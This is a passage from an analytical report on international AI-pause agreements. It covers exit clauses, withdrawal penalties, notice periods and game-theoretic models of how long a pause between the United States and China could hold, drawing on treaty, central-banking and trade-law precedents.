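That text also limited any extension to five years, and the two countries agreed to an extension in 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the main limits for another year after the treaty ended, but the United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. An enforcer could have blocked a suspension like Russia's but could not have kept the limits in force after the treaty expired.

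### Finke's five-year agreement

Finke surveyed nine arms-control and environmental treaties, including the first three in the table above. None of them specified what would have to be achieved before its limits could end. They mostly dealt with states that wanted to leave early. Finke therefore looked for conditions under which the members of an AI agreement should raise its limit on the computing power used for training, and judged them by four criteria, in this order of importance:

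- *Accuracy* is how well the condition tracks whether the dangers have really been dealt with, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper.
- *Preservation of sovereignty* is how much freedom states keep to change their minds. Finke thought that states with too little of it would be more likely to break the agreement.
- *Verifiability* is how clearly everyone can see that the condition has been met.
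- *Precedent* is how well similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

Finke rated seven options:

| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time passes | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A state leaves after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
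| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| States create a joint AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Safety research and society's defences improve enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| The parties specify a condition later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Only progress in safety research and society's defences scored high on accuracy, and nobody yet knows how much progress would be enough. Finke recommended limiting training immediately for five years and using that time to set up an organisation that would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic damage to society. They would also need the parties' approval, because the organisation might otherwise choose conditions that were too lax or too strict. If the parties could not agree, they could extend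 the limit for two years or let it end.

A state could also leave earlier on four months' notice if extraordinary events occurred. Finke based this period on a scenario in which an outsider that had been far behind had just acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and was starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so a member that gave notice when the work began could leave by the time the data centre was finished. Roughly a quarter of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods. Finke cautioned that the four-month figure assumes members cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's build-up, and that construction does not get faster.

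This reasoning limits how long the notice period can be, because a member must be free in time to respond to an outsider. The period must also be long enough for members to respond to each other. Four months meets both requirements if B can build as fast as anyone ever has. But if B needs twelve months, the fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt data centre, A could prepare in secret, give four months' notice and race alone for eight months.

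If an outsider threatens all the members, they have a reason to raise the limit together, and they could do so immediately. A member would need to leave quickly on its own mainly if another member was friendly with the outsider and refused to raise the limit. The agreement could therefore let the members suspend it together quickly but require longer notice from a member that leaves alone.

Finke would drop the exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, and cited the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputed withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the NPT. But the Washington Naval Treaty had an exit clause, and Japan used it without having to give a reason. The parties could not leave in peacetime before the end of 1936, so their experience is better evidence for a minimum term than for a pause that nobody can leave.

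### The draft by MIRI's researchers

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to prevent anyone from building AI much smarter than people until it is safe, which they think could take decades. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a full draft treaty. Its terms differ from Finke's on almost every point:

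| | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Five years, unless the parties agree on what follows | Unlimited, with a review every three years |
| Notice for leaving | Four months | Twelve months |
| What a departing state must give up | Nothing specified | All large groups of AI chips and the equipment to make them |
| Who can change the terms | The parties, on a new organisation's proposal | A council that starts with only the United States and China, by consensus |

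Under Scher and colleagues' terms, leaving would not free A to race. During the notice period, A would have to hand over or disable every group of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other states could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. MIRI's Technical Governance Team argued that departing states would be especially dangerous because the agreement's members would probably hold most of the world's AI hardware.

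B could rely on such a pause if A really gave up its chips. But nobody could easily make the United States or China do so, and a strike on either could start a nuclear war. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build. For parties that wanted more assurance, they mentioned the option of switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips.

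The draft makes restricting AI easier than permitting it. The head of its technical body could tighten the limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Medium-sized training runs would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either country could block one.

The two proposals also differ in what happens if the parties cannot agree. Under Finke's proposal, the pause ends after five years, so a party that wants to race only has to reject every condition. B would at least know the date in advance and could prepare, so both would probably race and get a payoff of 1 each. Under the MIRI draft, the pause continues, so a party that wants to keep it only has to refuse any change. Finke's default is safer if governments are likely to keep a mistaken pause, and MIRI's is safer if they are likely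 to abandon a necessary one.

### When two governments can agree at everyone else's expense

A serious objection to joint revision is that the two governments may agree too easily. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could together raise the limit for the whole world. They would have to send the proposal to the other parties, which could make suggestions but not vote. Suppose a higher limit is worth 4 to each of the two instead of 3, but leaves each of a hundred other countries worse off by 1. The change would pass even though the two would gain 2 between them and the others would lose 100.

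Scher and colleagues wanted few decision-makers so that the agreement could adapt quickly, and argued that requiring consensus would protect it from short-term pressure to weaken it. Consensus protects the limit when only one government is under pressure, but not when companies in both countries lobby to weaken it or when both governments decide that a larger model would be useful to their armies.

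Treaty law gives the other members more protection. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, every party to a multilateral treaty may take part in deciding on an amendment, and an amendment does not bind a party that rejects it. Under Article 41, two members may not change the terms between themselves if this would affect the others' rights or defeat the treaty's purpose. These rules are defaults, and the MIRI draft replaces them. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft instead requires every party to accept an amendment, so a single small state could block one, although the council could still change the limit by majority vote.

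Articles 36 and 37 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allow the parties to a treaty to give an outside state a right that they cannot later take away without its consent. The United States and China could use this to promise other countries that the limit would not rise without those countries' approval. To make the promise effective, they would also have to let some of those countries hold keys to the chips, since a legal right alone would not stop the two governments from unlocking the chips.

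The United States and China could keep the power to tighten the limit themselves but require three out of five other countries to approve any increase. If each country judged independently and was wrong one time in ten, the majority would rarely be wrong, as with a vote among five copies of an AI system. Requiring all five to approve would block about 41% of safe increases. The countries might not judge independently, though, if they depended on the United States or China for their chips.

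## Letting a party leave at a price

The parties could also let either side leave without anyone's consent if it pays a set price. In the running example, A gains 1 by racing while B pauses, so a price above 1 would stop A from leaving just to get ahead. Now suppose an epidemic breaks out and A wants to design a vaccine with a training run that the pause forbids. If leaving is worth 6 more to A than staying, A will still leave at any price below 6.

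At a price of 3, A would lose 2 by leaving to get ahead but gain 3 by leaving during the epidemic. If A pays, B can infer that the emergency is real without inspecting A's hospitals or believing its ministers. The price separates honest requests from dishonest ones as long as it is more than a cheat would gain by leaving and less than leaving is worth in an emergency.

Researchers have worked out versions of this idea for central banks, savers, trade treaties and software agents. Each version relies on an assumption that may not hold in an AI race.

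### Overriding a central bank

Governments can raise output for a while by letting prices rise faster than people expect. But people learn to expect the faster rise, and then prices rise without any gain in output. One remedy is to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. Such a banker keeps inflation low but does too little to help when a shock hits the economy.

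In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), Lohmann let the government dismiss its central banker, but only by accepting a loss. Suppose a shock of size *s* causes the government a loss of *s*² if the banker ignores it, and dismissal causes a loss of 4. The government will put up with shocks of 1 or 2. A shock of 3 would cause a loss of 9, so the government would rather dismiss the banker, who foresees this and helps just enough to bring the loss down to 4. Debelle and Fischer noted in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* that the banker therefore responds proportionately more to large shocks than to small ones. The government gets low inflation in ordinary years and help in extreme ones, and never has to dismiss the banker.

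This works only if the government can't avoid the penalty for dismissing the banker, and the banker knows roughly how large both the penalty and the shock are. In an AI pause, a council with discretion over the limit on training runs could play the banker's role. But the banker and the government disagree only about how to serve the same public, whereas B bears most of the loss if A overrides the council to win. If the council gave way whenever A was about to override it, it would do so as readily when A wanted to win as when A needed to respond to an epidemic.

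A guardian that is too hard to override can also do harm. Debelle and Fischer found that industrialised countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation but tended to lose more output in recessions. In the early 1980s, Germany, whose central bank was very independent, lost output worth about 3.6% of GDP for each percentage point that inflation fell, compared with 1.8% in the United States. The two economies differed in other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the bank's independence caused the larger loss.

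### Freedom up to a limit

In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005) asked what rule people should set for themselves if they expect both real needs and temptations. In their model, a saver will later learn how urgently she needs money, but by then she will also be tempted to overspend. Nobody else can observe her need. She can rule out some choices beforehand, but she cannot arrange payments to or from anyone else.

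They found that the best rule always includes a minimum level of saving. For many distributions of needs, that minimum is the whole rule, and she can save as much as she likes above it.

Suppose she has 90 to divide between now and later, and her need *n* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. With a clear head, she would divide the money in the ratio *n* to 1, but temptation will make her divide it in the ratio *n* to 0.8. If her utility is logarithmic, the best rule lets her spend up to 50 now. When *n* is below 1, she spends less than 50, though still somewhat more than she should. When *n* is above 1, she spends exactly 50. When *n* is 1.5, she should spend 54, so the rule leaves her 4 short of what she really needs.

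Without the limit, she would spend more than 54 whenever *n* was above 1.2, and even the greatest need doesn't justify that. The limit is slightly below 54 because it suits the average need, 1.25, among everyone it restrains.

She could instead let herself exceed the limit by throwing some money away. Amador and colleagues found that this makes the rule worse when a simple minimum is best, because the waste hurts her when her need is real. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, later corrected two of the paper's results and showed that the best rule can include such waste, even when her need is greatest. The case for a hard limit over a wasteful price is therefore less general than it first appeared. It also assumes that nobody can receive the payment, but in a pause B can receive it.

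Based on the model, a useful addition to a pause would be an allowance of computing power that each side could use in emergencies without explanation, as long as the allowance was too small to win the race with.

### Escape clauses in trade agreements

Two governments that have agreed to keep tariffs low cannot foresee how hard their own industries will lobby for protection next year. In the model in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001), a government under pressure can keep the agreement, break it, or use an *escape clause*, which lets it raise tariffs for a while and then return to the agreement, provided it pays a penalty.

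If the penalty is very low, governments use the clause so often that the agreement achieves little. If it is too high, a government under severe pressure breaks the agreement instead, and cooperation ends for good. A government will pay at most what future cooperation is worth to it. In the running example, a pause is worth 2 more than a race in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.9, those gains total 18, so A would pay up to 18 to preserve the pause.

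Nobody has to force A to pay, because B would end the pause if A didn't. An international body only has to confirm that A paid. Rosendorff and Milner also argued that governments are more willing to sign an agreement when they know they can temporarily escape it.

The best-known clause of this kind is Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governed most world trade before the World Trade Organization (WTO) opened in 1995. A member could raise barriers when imports were seriously injuring one of its industries, but had to compensate the exporting countries or accept retaliation. Members used the clause only 150 times from 1950 to 1994 and protected their industries in less burdensome ways instead. They invoked the antidumping clause, which required no compensation, more than 2,000 times from 1970 onwards, and pressed exporters to limit their sales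 "voluntarily".

When governments set up the WTO, they banned those voluntary limits and made the escape clause easier to use by ruling out retaliation for the first three years of a measure. Members then used it more, applying 12 measures in both 2019 and 2020, according to Opportimes, compared with about three a year under the old terms. The limit on retaliation is probably part of the reason, though the WTO also has more members than GATT had. The clause is still in regular use, and a WTO committee reviewed 38 safeguard actions in April 2026, according to SteelOrbis' *WTO reviews safeguard measures with focus on steel products* (2026).

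Some WTO members still prefer another exit. The United States, for example, has defended its steel measures under GATT's separate national security exception, as World Trade Scanner reported in *Steel Trade Wars Debated in WTO*. The parties to an AI pause could make the same mistake by charging heavily for a suspension while exempting any training run a government calls defensive.

Rosendorff and Milner noticed that arms treaties rarely allow a temporary escape, and suggested that this is because leaders face fewer sudden domestic pressures over weapons than over trade. Their model also assumes that cooperation can resume as before after an escape. That is possible after a year of high tariffs but perhaps not after a year of unrestricted weapons building, which may be another reason arms treaties rarely allow one.

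### Software agents that buy their way out

*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proposed contracts between software agents that either side could cancel at any time, for any reason, by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance. Sandholm and Lesser argued that listing every emergency in the agreement often fails because nobody can foresee every event, the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable, and a party may lie about an event that only it can observe.

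In one of their examples, adapted here to freight, a shipper's software hires a carrier's software for a delivery. The shipper may later find another carrier at any price from 0 to 100, and the carrier may later find another job paying anything from 0 to 110. If both wait, the shipper would pay 50 on average and the carrier would earn 55, so no binding price suits both. But they can agree on 52.5 if the shipper may cancel by paying the carrier 30 and the carrier may cancel by paying the shipper 20. The shipper's expected cost then falls to about 46, and the carrier's expected income rises to about 62.

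However, the carrier won't always cancel when it should. Suppose it must decide first. It would gain by cancelling for any job that pays more than 72.5, which covers the 52.5 it gives up and the penalty of 20. But there is a 22.5% chance that the shipper will find a price below 22.5 and cancel, in which case the carrier would be free without paying anything and would collect 30. The carrier therefore doesn't cancel unless the other job pays more than 87.

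Sandholm and Lesser proved that both sides can gain from such contracts despite these delays. They assumed that each side knows the odds of the other's offers, that the two sides' offers are independent, and that whoever cancels pays. Emergencies during a pause may not be independent, because an epidemic can strike both countries at once.

Suppose leaving would be worth 5 to A in such an epidemic, but A must pay B 4 to leave. A gains 1 by leaving now. If B pays first, both are released and A gains 9, the 5 from leaving plus B's payment of 4. If there is a one-in-four chance of that, waiting is worth 2.25, so A waits. B reasons in the same way, and neither starts work on a vaccine.

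### When winning is worth more than any emergency

A price can separate honest requests to leave from dishonest ones only if a party gains more by leaving in an emergency than by leaving to cheat. Suppose A values winning alone at 10 instead of 4. It then gains 7 by leaving to win and only 6 by leaving in an epidemic. At a price of 5, A leaves in both cases, and at a price of 8 it leaves in neither. At a price of 6.5, it leaves only to win, so B should take payment as evidence that A is racing.

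Adjusting the price does not fix this. If leaders believe that the winner of an AI race will dominate the world for good, they will value winning more than responding to almost any emergency. A government may also want to do both, and a training run that starts as vaccine research may produce a model with many other uses.

The parties can instead change what A gets for its money. Suppose A may run only the one training job it has described, with B's inspectors in the data centre, and must delete the model when the epidemic ends. This might cut a cheat's gain from 7 to 1 but the value in an epidemic only from 6 to 5. A price of 3 would then work again. So a price works much better for a narrow suspension than for leaving altogether, provided inspectors can tell what the model is for and whether A has kept a copy.

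The price must also hurt both sides about equally, because a sum that a rich state would hardly notice might keep a poorer one from acting in a real emergency. Rosendorff and Milner expected governments that yield more easily to lobbying to want a lower price.

### Who receives the payment

If A races alone, B gets 0 instead of 3. If A had to pay B 3 to leave, the payment would make up for B's loss, and A would leave only if it gained more than B lost. Legal scholars call this *efficient breach*. This gives the parties a reason to choose 3 from the prices between 1 and 6, but only if money can make up for B's loss, which it cannot do if A's lead threatens B's survival.

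B could not profit here by faking evidence, as a victim who collects a fine could, because A decides whether to leave and pay. But if B received more than it lost when A left, it might profit by causing an emergency that leads A to leave, for instance by attacking A's hospital computers. To remove that incentive, the parties could set a price of 5, give B 3 and send the rest to a neutral fund.

Sending the whole payment to the fund would also reduce the incentive to wait. Sandholm and Lesser considered contracts in which neither side pays if both cancel. Suppose this rule applies in the epidemic that strikes both countries, and any payment goes to the fund. Asking to leave is then worth 2 to A on average, while waiting is worth 1.25, so A asks. But B gets no compensation if A leaves alone.

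### Collecting from a state that has just won

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a government pays because it wants the others to keep cooperating. A state that has just won the race no longer needs their cooperation. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a lasting lead gives A an extra 1 in every round, worth 10 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. If A has to pay only after racing for a round, it will pay only if it has failed to win, and will then pay at most 18. Even with the price set at 18, A gains on average by leaving to race if its chance of a lasting lead is above about 63%. If A has to pay before it leaves, any price above 10 deters it, however likely it is to win.

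A machine could collect the payment in advance. The locks on A's chips would open only once the money had reached B or the fund, so nobody would have to collect it from the winner afterward. But if A breaks the locks secretly, it pays nothing unless the machine also holds a deposit to seize. If inspectors detect half of all secret exits and the open exit costs 3, the deposit must be worth more than 6, plus whatever A gains from surprise, or A will prefer to leave in secret.

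As with escrow, a winner may seize the deposit or be too rich to miss it. The winner's wealth also means that a price high enough to deter it may be too high for an honest state to pay. If victory would make money worth a tenth as much to A, the price must be 70 to impose a loss of 7 on A after it wins, and no honest state would pay 70 to leave in an emergency worth 6. Collecting the price earlier doesn't help, because a state that expects to win won't mind having spent the money.

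The parties could therefore make A give up its lead, instead of money, if it left. A machine could hold copies of A's most advanced models and, if A left, send them to B and unlock B's chips. If B caught up at once, A would get 1 from the race, less than the 3 from pausing, even if it valued winning alone at 10. If an epidemic made leaving worth an extra 6 to A, it would still lose that difference of 2 if B raced in response, but would come out 4 ahead. This penalty would deter a state that wanted to win without stopping one that needed a vaccine.

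It would also put dangerous models in the hands of a second government, which could not meaningfully give them back when the emergency ended. B might provoke an emergency to obtain the models, and would need enough chips to use them before A pulled ahead. B would also have to be sure that the machine held A's best models, because A could defeat the arrangement by keeping a better one elsewhere.

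## How long an agreement must bind to end an AI race

With a notice period or a penalty for leaving, the parties must still decide how long the pause should last. If everyone knows the end date, each side has a reason to cheat just before it, but a pause with no end date means permanently giving up the benefits of more advanced AI.

### A known last day

Suppose A and B agree to pause for exactly three rounds, with the payoffs of the running example and no enforcer. The pause unravels from the last round backward, like Schelling's exchange of small payments. A breach in the third round can't be punished later, so both sides race in that round. Pausing in the second round therefore can't secure a pause in the third, so both race in the second round too, and the same reasoning applies to the first.

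| What A expects both sides to do | A's total if it goes along | A's total if it races one round sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in all three rounds | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 |
| Race in round 3 | 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 |
| Race from round 2 | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 |

Both therefore race from the start, and each gets 3 in total instead of 9.

The parties could avoid this if they didn't know which round was the last. If an enforcer drew lots after each round to decide whether the pause continued, one round of penance could still deter a breach. With a discount factor of 0.9, this would work only if the chance of continuing were at least 37% and a breach gave the cheat no lasting lead.

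The fine of 2 from the running example also solves the problem if the enforcer can still collect it after the pause ends. But a fine on racing doesn't stop anyone from preparing to race. Under Finke's five-year term, both governments would know years ahead when the limit might lapse, and whichever had gathered more chips and engineers by then would start with an advantage.

### A pause without an end

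A permanent pause has no end date, but people give up more the longer it lasts. Suppose a race is worth 1 to each side every year. The pause is worth 3 in its first year and 0.5 less each year after that, because people go without the medicines and economic growth that AI would have provided. By the fifth year the pause is worth no more than a race, and in the sixth both sides would rather race, even if neither wants to get ahead of the other.

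Advocates of slowing down mostly accept this. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Semafor that its members were "not exactly de-growthers" and wanted to avoid the risks to enjoy the abundance. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thought even a temporary halt would probably be a blunder, because development might resume in a worse position. He preferred to adjust the speed of progress to how well institutions were coping. That avoids a single dangerous restart date, but rivals would have to keep agreeing on a speed.

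### Why the time to respond shrinks

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) modelled how long a pause between two AI powers could hold. In the model, the leading country is six months ahead of the follower. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader.

*Catch-up time* is how long a party that breaks out needs to match a rival that stays paused. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap narrows. It supplies about four-fifths of the follower's progress at first, but the follower covers the last stretch mostly through its own, slower research. If that research ran at a constant speed, catch-up would take ln(1 + *u*)/*d* months, where *d* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the initial ratio of progress from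 diffusion to progress from the follower's own research. With *d* at 0.133 and *u* at 3.9, the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

During the pause, neither side trains a more capable model, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumed that computing power doubles every six months and that research goes twice as fast with four times the computing power. A follower that breaks out after a year can therefore do research twice as fast as one that breaks out on the first day, and would catch up in 8.61 months. One that breaks out after two years would catch up in 5.74 months. The leader's models stay equally far ahead throughout the pause.

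The leader's *response window* is the time it has to answer a breakout before it is too late. It equals the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. Gan's main example sets the restart time at zero, so the window equals the catch-up time and also shrinks from 12 months to 5.74.

### What both sides will pay for monitoring

Gan's payoffs have the same order as those in the running example:

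| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | Each gets 2.5 | Leader gets 0.6, follower gets 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader gets 3.2, follower gets 0.6 | Each gets 1.0 |

Surviving is worth 1 to each country, and control over the outcome is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one advances alone. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. If both pause, each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

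If a country learns of the other's breakout within its response window, it restarts and both get 1.0. If it doesn't, the cheat gets 3.2. Compared with complying, the cheat gains 0.7 if it isn't detected in time and loses 1.5 if it is, so a breakout has no expected benefit once the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

Suppose monitors would discover a breakout at an average rate of *m* per month. The chance that they do so within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For this to reach 32%, *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*, so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than 1.5, the difference between pausing together and racing together. Writing *C* for the payoff when both pause, *T* for an unanswered breakout, *R* for a race and *k* for the unit cost of monitoring, Gan's condition is:

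ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)]/*w* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/*k*

The left side is the monitoring needed to deter a breakout, and the right side is the most monitoring either country will pay for. With Gan's numbers, the inequality becomes 0.383/*w* ≤ 1.5/27, so the window must be at least 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time in months | Payoff from the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
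| 0 | 12.00 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.699 |

Catch-up time passes 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the parties could still buy enough monitoring to deter a breakout, but each would do better by racing, which gives a payoff of 1.0.

This is a low standard of safety, because a 32% chance of detection only makes cheating unprofitable on average. A government that broke out anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To reduce that to 10%, the parties would need six times as much monitoring. Even at the start, that would cost each of them about 5.2, more than twice what the pause is worth.

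### What moves the date

Gan recalculated the last month in which the pause could hold under other assumptions:

| Change to the main example | Last month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The pause never holds |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
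| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Matched safety research helps by making the pause worth more. Gan's simulations suggested that such research would cut the risk of catastrophe during and after a three-year pause by about a third. In the game, if both sides pause, a cut of that size lowers the risk from 10% to 6.8% and raises each side's payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting and each side will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. Inspectors would also have to verify the safety research, but the pause would still last longer than in the main example if the extra work raised the cost of monitoring by less than 27%.

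All these dates rest on illustrative inputs. Gan wrote that there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control, and the monitoring cost of 27 is also a choice. The direction of change is better supported than the dates, because a breakout will get faster as long as the number of chips available for it keeps growing. A cap on new chips could therefore stop breakouts from getting faster, but people would lose the other uses of those chips.

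In the model, being overtaken also counts as a decisive loss. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that broke out at the start overtook a leader that waited the full three years, but the leader restarted and still reached the most advanced stage first. Breaking out would therefore benefit the follower only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it to disable the leader's weapons.

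### How long would be long enough

A pause that holds is useful only if it lasts long enough to make AI safer. In Gan's scenario, a race at full speed ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. A one-year joint pause spent on safety research lowers this to 27%. Two years lower it to 7%, three to 2.3% and four to 1.5%, so most of the benefit comes early. These figures depend on the scenario's assumptions. If AI takes twice as long to advance between the two stages that Gan modelled, a two-year pause leaves a 26% risk instead of 7%.

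The figures also assume that once one country has safely developed advanced AI, it can remove the danger from the other's project. If it cannot, a two-year pause leaves the risk at 79%, because the other country later goes through the same dangerous stages with less safety knowledge. How long a pause must last therefore depends mainly on whether both countries learn from the research done during it.

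A scheduled end can also make a breakout less attractive. If the follower needs seven months to catch up and the leader will restart in six anyway, the follower cannot overtake the leader in time. With the numbers in the main example, a pause of up to about 25.8 months would remain supportable throughout, because from month 18.9 onwards the leader would restart before the follower could catch up. A two-year pause would therefore hold, but a three-year pause would not. However, Gan did not work out how much a follower gains by cheating late and merely narrowing the gap. If that gain is large enough, the last-day problem returns.

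### Terms that go stale

If the parties lock in just enough monitoring to deter a breakout on the first day, a year later that monitoring would have only a 24% chance of catching one in time. A breakout would then be worth 0.24 × 1.0 + 0.76 × 3.2 = 2.67, more than the 2.5 from complying. The agreement would stop being credible because the parties could not increase the monitoring.

Deadlines become outdated in the same way. Gan gave the example of a rule that inspectors must detect a breach within a year, which suits a catch-up time of 12 months. If the follower breaks out at month 12 and the inspectors discover it ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the follower had already caught up more than a month before. Scher and colleagues similarly thought their draft treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI could make it less effective.

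The parties could write a schedule of monitoring increases into the agreement, or have the enforcer raise monitoring automatically as it counts more chips. That works only for changes the parties know how to measure.

Suppose better training methods doubled the useful work each chip could do every six months, on top of the growth in computing power that Gan assumed. If both rivals knew the methods, this would be like computing power doubling every three months, and the pause could hold only until month 10.9 instead of 18.9. A schedule based on the number of chips would not account for this change. If only the leader knew the methods, the follower might need longer to catch up, at least until the methods leaked.

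So even parties who care only about credibility need a right to revise the terms. They mainly need the power to tighten monitoring and shorten deadlines, which they can grant without giving anyone the power to lift the limit on training. But more monitoring exposes more secrets, and a state could object to an increase either to protect its secrets or because it was planning a breakout.

### Resuming the pause after a breach

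In Gan's game, a country that discovers a breakout in time restarts its own programme, and each country gets a payoff of 1.0. Both would rather return to the pause, which would give each of them 2.5. Gan ruled this out by assuming that a country cannot stop once it has begun to advance and that nobody renegotiates after a breach. Without those assumptions, restarting as a punishment is not renegotiation-proof.

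The assumption matters a great deal. If A could return to the pause without penalty when caught, it would get 2.5 when B detected the breakout and 3.2 when B did not, so it would cheat unless detection was certain. If B instead makes A give up 0.75 to resume, half of what A gains by resuming, deterrence requires a 48% chance of timely detection and a response window of at least 11.9 months. With Gan's other numbers, the pause would then fail within its first month. The original dates hold only if B can make A give up the full 1.5.

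A machine could make Gan's assumption true. When it detected a breakout, it could unlock the honest side's chips and keep them unlocked for a year, even if both governments agreed to lock them again. That would restore deterrence by committing both countries to a race with a 40% chance of catastrophe. Gan assumed that every finding of a breach is true, but a real machine could start the same race over a false alarm. If the enforcer could reliably collect the money, it would be safer to make A pay B a large fine and then let both return to the pause.

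### Plan A's five-year pause

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a deal called Plan A, in which governments delay superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans in every way) until 2040. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. They let AI advance slowly under inspection, pause development when AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume five years later. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

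AI 2040 Plan A considers an immediate and complete halt, called Plan S, but predicts that it would plausibly collapse into another dangerous race within a decade or so. The main reason, quoted in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, is that treaties cannot last forever. Another concern is that a longer pause would give a secret project more time to succeed. The plan treats Plan S as preferable if the deal were stable and more capable AI did little to help safety research. Even the versions of Plan S it favors most would let development resume after several years.

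Five years is still much longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. If computing power kept doubling every six months, the follower's catch-up time under Gan's equations would fall to about five weeks by the end of a five-year pause. Even at half the monitoring cost, the pause would hold for only about three years. The comparison is loose because Gan's pause begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering, well before the level at which Plan A stops.

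Stopping later may leave even less time to respond. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI would normally take two months to go from surpassing the best human experts to superintelligence. A secret project with fewer chips would presumably take longer. But if the response window were only two months, monitoring would have to cost less than a third of Gan's figure for the pause to hold at all.

Plan A projects that AI will make monitoring much better by then. According to *plan a by ai 2040*, a review of the plan, AI systems would be weak at enforcing the deal at first but would improve significantly. In the scenario, reliable lie detection later makes agreements more stable, because anyone who intends to cheat needs an excuse for refusing a test. If lie detection became that reliable, the cost of monitoring might fall faster than the response window shrank. Relying on this is risky because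 the parties would have to sign before they knew whether it worked, and a government could still refuse to have its leaders tested.

The plan is also meant to limit what either side could do if the deal ended. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could quickly seize them. Each owner would then destroy its chips to keep them out of the other's hands. The plan's term for this is "mutually assured compute destruction". It would slow a renewed race between two honest parties. But a party with a hidden data centre would keep the chips there while its rival destroyed most of its own, so the arrangement could make a secret project more valuable. Larsen also acknowledged that the new data centres would speed up AI research after a breakdown if nobody destroyed them.

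### Whether fear of shared ruin is enough

Plan A tracks chips so that neither side can defect even if it wants to. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* described this as making the deal "trustless". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argued that states do not need a guarantee this strong. People who want their country to race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman replied that the same assumption makes racing disastrous for that state, because its rivals might attack before it finished, it might lose control of a system able to defeat the armies of great powers, and whoever controlled the system could use it to take power at home.

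They concluded that informed governments face a *trust dilemma*, in which each prefers mutual restraint to racing and races only if it expects the other to. The states would then need a reliable way to verify restraint much more than a machine to punish breaches. This corresponds to A valuing winning alone at 2 instead of 4. The last-day problem also disappears, because even in the final round, if its rival pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and only 2 by racing.

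The disagreement with Gan comes from a fairly small difference in one assumed probability. An unanswered breakout is worth 3.2 in Gan's game because the country that breaks out faces a 20% risk of catastrophe. If that country put the risk at 34%, a breakout would be worth 2.5, the same as the pause, and nobody would need monitoring to deter it. Better evidence of the danger could therefore do more for a pause than a stronger lock.

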